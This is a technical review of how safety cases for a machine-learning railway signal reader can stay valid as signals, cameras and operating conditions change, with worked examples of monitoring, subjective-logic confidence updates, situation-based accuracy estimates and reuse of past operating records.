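A similar plan for a signal reader could cover new housings that keep the existing lamp colours and arrangement. It could require tests on at least 35 separate signals with 50 passages each, a correct reading of every installed signal, and a limit on new errors in reading old signals. The developer would run each retrained version in shadow mode first, keep the test images from the training team, and withdraw the update if the error monitor raised an alarm. The plan would not cover a new type of camera or a change in what a light means.

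The main objection is that the authority would have to approve the tests before anyone knew what the next housing looked like. If the plan overlooked a problem, such as LEDs that appear unlit in short exposures, several updates could pass with the same defect. A doctor can also question the output of many medical devices, whereas a driverless train acts on its model's output immediately. A railway authority could reduce this risk by approving a plan for only a few updates, or by limiting the plan to trains with a driver until the first updates had proved reliable.

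## Keeping the safety case valid

An authority examines the safety case before it approves a train or a plan for updating the train's model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Because the definition includes the environment, a change beside the track can invalidate the safety case even if the train is unchanged.

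*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model misreads at most one signal in 10,000". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Safety cases also contain assumptions, which the argument relies on but does not prove.

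According to Lee and colleagues, the justification in aerospace, rail and nuclear power largely stays the same until the next design change or certification cycle. That works when the engineers responsible for the system make most of the changes that matter, but for a signal reader, the infrastructure manager makes many of those changes.

### A small safety case for the signal reader

The top claim is that the signal reader is acceptably safe on the authorised lines. The table lists six supporting claims, with error limits from the running example, and shows how three changes affect each. "Unsupported" means the claim may still be true but the evidence no longer shows it.

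| Claim | Evidence | New housing | New camera | New meaning for a light pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model misreads at most 1 in 10,000 signals with listed housings | 29,956 error-free test readings | Stands | Unsupported | Stands |
| 2. The test images represent the signals that trains meet | Comparison of the test set with the register of signal designs | False | False | Stands |
| 3. The test labels name the correct lights | Check by a second person | Stands | Stands | Stands |
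| 4. The model misreads at most 2 in 10,000 signals overall | Claims 1 to 3 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Stands |
| 5. Each reading arrives in time for braking | Timing tests on the train's computer | Stands | Unsupported | Stands |
| 6. The control program responds correctly to each indication | Code review and tests against the operating rules | Stands | Stands | False |

The top claim depends on claims 4, 5 and 6, so any of the three changes leaves it unsupported. A new camera requires more repair work than a new meaning, because it affects almost everything the testers measured, whereas a new meaning affects only the control program.

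Claim 2 is the assumption that EPSF worries about. As worded, it becomes false as soon as crews install one new housing, which would make the safety case impossible to maintain. A better version is "untested housings make up at most 0.01% of encounters". Claim 4 then follows from this and claim 1, even if the model misreads every untested housing. The safety case would need separate claims for other ways the images might be unrepresentative, such as the share taken at night, and for the risk at the untested signals.

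### Where existing methods put this assumption

AMLAS, a method developed by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, divides the work into six stages, from deciding what the model must do to installing it. Each stage has a template for the argument. In the data stage, developers argue that the data are sufficient by showing that the data meet requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

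The claim that "the test images represent the line" mostly concerns relevance. One of the guidance's examples requires X-ray images to represent those from machine types A, B and C, which UK hospitals use. A signal reader could have the same requirement for types of signal housing. When developers validate the data, they must consider how their samples differ from the real environment.

This validation takes place before the model enters service. AMLAS also requires measures to monitor the key assumptions throughout operation and to reduce the risk if one fails. In its example, developers assume that a car will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. A sensor can measure light directly but can't determine whether a signal's housing is in the test set, so the train needs the register or an imperfect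 image monitor.

The AMLAS template also includes a claim that the model continues to meet its safety requirements in operation, which corresponds to EPSF's requirement R2. Hawkins and colleagues say that a complete safety case would need argument and evidence for this claim, but they refer readers to other guidance. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues have since addressed part of the problem in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, which covers components that developers retrain on new data during operation. A separate report, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), includes a template for systems that change over time.

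The safe.trAIn project started from known weaknesses of machine learning. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, break each weakness into goals and turn each goal into a requirement with a yes-or-no answer. For example, they divide "lack of robustness" into a list of conditions, including sensor noise, poor light and dust on the lens. For each condition i, the requirement is

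performance on dataset Dᵢ ≥ threshold vᵢ

Schnitzer and colleagues apply their method to a model that finds the track in camera images, and work through wrong labels, synthetic data and robustness. They name data drift as a concern after deployment but don't work through it. The method could cover drift with a requirement such as the 0.01% limit on untested housings, provided that someone checked regularly, instead of once, whether the requirement was met. They set no numerical thresholds and state that the method doesn't estimate the probability of harm, so it can help organise an argument about the signal reader but can't replace the error limit.

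*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives ANSI/UL 4600's two conditions for a valid argument. Evidence must support every claim, and the evidence must itself be valid, meaning that factual, objective data support it. On a strict reading, an old test report still meets the second condition after the housing changes, because the model did read those 29,956 signals correctly. The argument then fails the first condition, because the report no longer supports claim 4. Engineers should therefore keep the report and correct the claim that cites it.

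The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the risk that an AI component in a road vehicle causes unsafe behaviour because of inadequate output, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Thomas and Conrad explain that it supplements the existing road-safety standards and gives generic guidance on system architecture. Railways have no similar specification, and their software standard, EN 50716, mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt the rules of other industries over the coming years. Until then, an applicant can borrow the structure of a road-vehicle safety argument but has to justify each part to the railway authority.

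### Linking monitors to claims

Most of these methods rely on a person to notice that an assumption has failed and work out which claims depend on it. Researchers have proposed automating this since at least 2015, when Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the idea of a dynamic safety case.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, attach machine-readable notes to the claims. A note can name the monitor that watches an assumption, the lowest acceptable confidence in the claim, and the estimated cost of producing new evidence. For claim 2 of the signal reader, the process would work like this:

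1. Engineers attach a monitor that calculates the share of encounters with untested housings.
2. When the share passes 0.01%, the software marks the claim "Reopened" and attaches the monitor's log.
3. It follows the links and classifies the other claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Claim 4 becomes uncertain, and claim 6 remains valid.
4. Engineers decide how to repair each affected claim, with priority for safety-critical ones and attention to cost.
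5. When the new test results are ready, the software adds them to the claim and gives it a new version number.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works at design time. They tried it on a model of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. When the results of a mathematical check on the robot's behaviour change, their software rewrites the matching part of the safety argument. The monitoring and repair stages are still proposals, so they haven't shown how well the software would handle a false alarm or a missing link between two claims.

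### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Marking a claim as open or closed treats one bad reading and a hundred in the same way. Herd and Heinemann instead give each claim three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the numbers are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

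With no observations, uncertainty is 1. It shrinks as observations accumulate, whatever their result.

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. In service, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. After each group of ten, the software adds the new observations to the old ones, then penalizes violations by moving part of the belief to disbelief.

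The table shows the calculation for one group of ten frames. It assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief calculated from those ten frames alone, which fits the paper's description. With three violations, that share is 3/12, or a quarter. The table leaves out the extra uncertainty that the authors add at the start because they may not know how good the test data are.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
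|---|---|---|---|
| After testing | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| After ten frames with three violations, counts only | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| The same ten frames, with the penalty | 0.716 | 0.283 | 0.001 |

Adding the counts without the penalty would hardly change the belief, because 2,440 test results outweigh ten frames. The penalty makes the drop obvious. The belief would return to 0.956 only after about 1,330 groups without a violation. Starting with more uncertainty would shorten the recovery.

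Herd and Heinemann tested the method in a driving simulator. Belief fell in a scenario with violations and rose in one without them, and considerable uncertainty remained after a short night drive. These tests show that the values changed in the intended direction, but not that a belief of 0.716 corresponds to any particular risk. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, whereas a railway would have to get correct answers from signalling records or reviewers.

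The penalty also lowers belief too far when the model makes only the rare errors it is permitted. Suppose the signal reader starts with its 29,956 error-free readings, the monitor groups readings in tens, and every misreading counts as a violation. Each misreading then moves one-twelfth of the belief to disbelief. If the model made exactly the permitted one error in 10,000, belief would fall to about 0.11 after a million readings, even though claim 1 was true throughout. To avoid this, the operator would have to define a violation as an error rate above the limit, which takes far more than ten readings to establish.

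### Estimating accuracy by situation

A single belief for the whole scope of use can hide a problem in one part of it, as an average error rate does. Thomas and Conrad describe a proposal to divide the scope into many small cells and check that the training data represent each one. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses similar cells to keep a separate, continuously updated estimate for each situation, such as "rain, night".

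The system may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns an 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, a missed object adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. To get an overall estimate, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues tested this on a detector trained on American street scenes. The table shows how well it found people.

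| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The average does not show the failure in fog. Twenty-two people is a small sample, but if the detections were independent, a detector that found 65% of people would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of finding five or fewer of them. Combining the situations gave the same overall estimate as pooling all the results, 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur.

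In a separate simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles, but the situations were always known. When the team deliberately assigned clear-daytime results to other situations, the estimates for those situations became too optimistic, most visibly where there was little data.

Whether CUBICS would help with a new housing depends on how engineers define the situations. Suppose the reader has made 100 errors in a million readings in clear daylight, and then misreads five of 100 signals with a new housing. If the situations cover only weather and light, the estimated error rate for clear daylight rises from 1.00 to 1.05 in 10,000, which is too small a change to notice. If they include an "unlisted housing" category, that category starts with full uncertainty, and its estimated error rate is about 6% after those 100 readings.

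Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot account for situations that nobody has defined. It also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so years of good results could hide the effects of an ageing camera. Adding categories increases the number of readings needed. Five kinds of weather, three of light, ten housings and six indications make 900 situations, and demonstrating a 1% error limit in each would take about 269,000 error-free readings, spread evenly across them.

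### Automatic updates or periodic review

Supporters of continuous assurance argue that a safety case written before deployment can't describe a system whose surroundings keep changing. Zheng and colleagues consider certification based only on such a safety case poorly suited to learned systems. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is costly and error-prone, and tend to overestimate how much a change affects. Crews renew signals every day, so a British operator could hardly rewrite its safety case by hand each time.

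The argument for fixed expiry dates and periodic review is that they keep assessment independent. European rules require an independent body to assess significant changes, and software that restored a claim automatically would bypass that body. The operator would probably also own the monitor and choose its thresholds, and it would lose money whenever the software withdrew a claim. A precise-looking number can also discourage people from examining what produced it. Zheng and colleagues, who favour continuous assurance, warn against combining proofs, test statistics and field observations into a single confidence score, because these kinds of evidence differ in strength and rest on different assumptions.

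Assessors could approve the update rules in advance, as the FDA does with plans for changing medical devices, and then audit the records. Herd and Heinemann expect that regulators may prefer periodic summaries and audit trails to live signals, and their method would produce both. In Lee and colleagues' scheme, developers' software updates the safety case after each test, a public body or accredited company verifies the evidence before approval, and a registry keeps every verified version.

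Supporters of continuous updates can also point out that fixed review dates aren't tied to when changes happen. An annual review of a British signal reader would come after 1,200 to 1,900 renewals. Herd and Heinemann suggest gradual expiry, in which uncertainty grows with time unless new evidence arrives. If each test reading lost half its weight in a year, the 29,956 readings would count as 14,978, and the error limit would double to 2 in 10,000. But this rule would weaken the evidence for unchanged old housings, and it would still be far too slow to account for a new gantry installed the week after the test.

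Periodic review can catch problems that faster software can't, because an update rule covers only the changes its designers foresaw. A safety case could show high confidence while an undefined kind of signal spread across the network. Reviewers can ask whether the list of situations is still complete and whether the monitors would detect a failure.

The strongest objection to automatic updates applies only to restoring claims. If the software withdraws claim 4 and the train stops relying on the model, the operator may lose time, but passengers face little extra risk as long as the fallback is safe. If the software restores the claim wrongly, the train will rely on the model again without adequate evidence. An authority could therefore let software withdraw claims immediately but require an independent assessor to restore them. Each false alarm would then keep the model out of use until an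 assessor was available. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead assign low-impact claims to automation and high-stakes ones to people. Almost every claim in the signal reader's safety case is high-stakes, so their rule would lead to a similar result.

### Whether past operation still counts

An operator whose trains have run safely for years will want that record to count as evidence after a change, and railways already accept such evidence in some cases. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation in the railway standard EN 50129 for the two strictest safety levels, which includes a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience. The standard doesn't explain these figures. A million hours without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 30 times the 10⁻⁷ target.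 This limit applies only to the conditions in which the equipment ran.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes assessors for usually either accepting a system's whole operating record after a change or discarding it. It proposes counting part of the record when there is good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old. The paper relates this to the French GAME rule, which doesn't specify how much an old record should count.

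Their example is a self-driving car that stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor starts with three beliefs about its failure rate per driving scenario:

- The old rate is at most 10⁻⁴, with 80% confidence.
- The new rate is at most 10⁻⁴, with 80% confidence.
- The new rate is no higher than the old one, with 90% confidence. This reflects a fall in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%.

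In Bayesian reasoning, the assessor gives each possible pair of old and new failure rates a starting probability, called a prior, then multiplies it by the chance that the pair would produce the observed record. Many priors fit the three beliefs. The conservative version uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim, here that the new failure rate is at most 10⁻³.

The paper reports 84.4% confidence after 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter record, and 89.9% if there are also 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios, so an old winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth as much as a new summer one.

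Both confidence figures appear too high. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs.

| Prior probability | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Chance of 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios without failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just over 10⁻³ | 0.819 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | Just over 10⁻³ | Just over 10⁻³ | 0.301 | 0.030 |

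The claim is true in the top two rows, which make up 0.621/0.733, or 84.7%, of the total product. The same prior gives 82.7% without the winter record. A method that reports the lowest possible confidence can't report more than this. The exchange rate of 120 summer scenarios could still be right.

A longer record can reduce the conservative figure. With 29,956 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions, as many as the signal reader's test readings, this prior gives a confidence of only about 30%. A record that long is far more likely if the old failure rate was zero than if it was 10⁻⁴, and the new conditions are worse in the row where it was zero. The paper describes the benefit of old evidence as levelling off, which doesn't hold for this prior. An assessor could exclude such priors by adding further beliefs, but would have to justify those beliefs.

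The belief that the new conditions are no worse is hardest to support for a new signal housing. Weather records can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios than winter, but there are no comparable records for a housing that no train has passed, and the Austrian road-sign experiment suggests that human judgement of similarity is a poor substitute. If the assessor's confidence in "no worse" drops from 90% to 80%, there is a prior under which the 1,000 old scenarios don't raise the confidence at all.

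The signal reader's safety case can use the old record without this belief because it has separate claims for old and new housings. The old readings still count in full for the old housings, and the 296 new readings from the earlier retest example cover a new housing that makes up 1% of encounters. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) sets out the rule that when engineers edit a claim, each statistical guarantee stays tied to its original experiment and to the chance of error already allowed for it. The earlier retest calculation followed this rule by adding the two limits' chances of being wrong.
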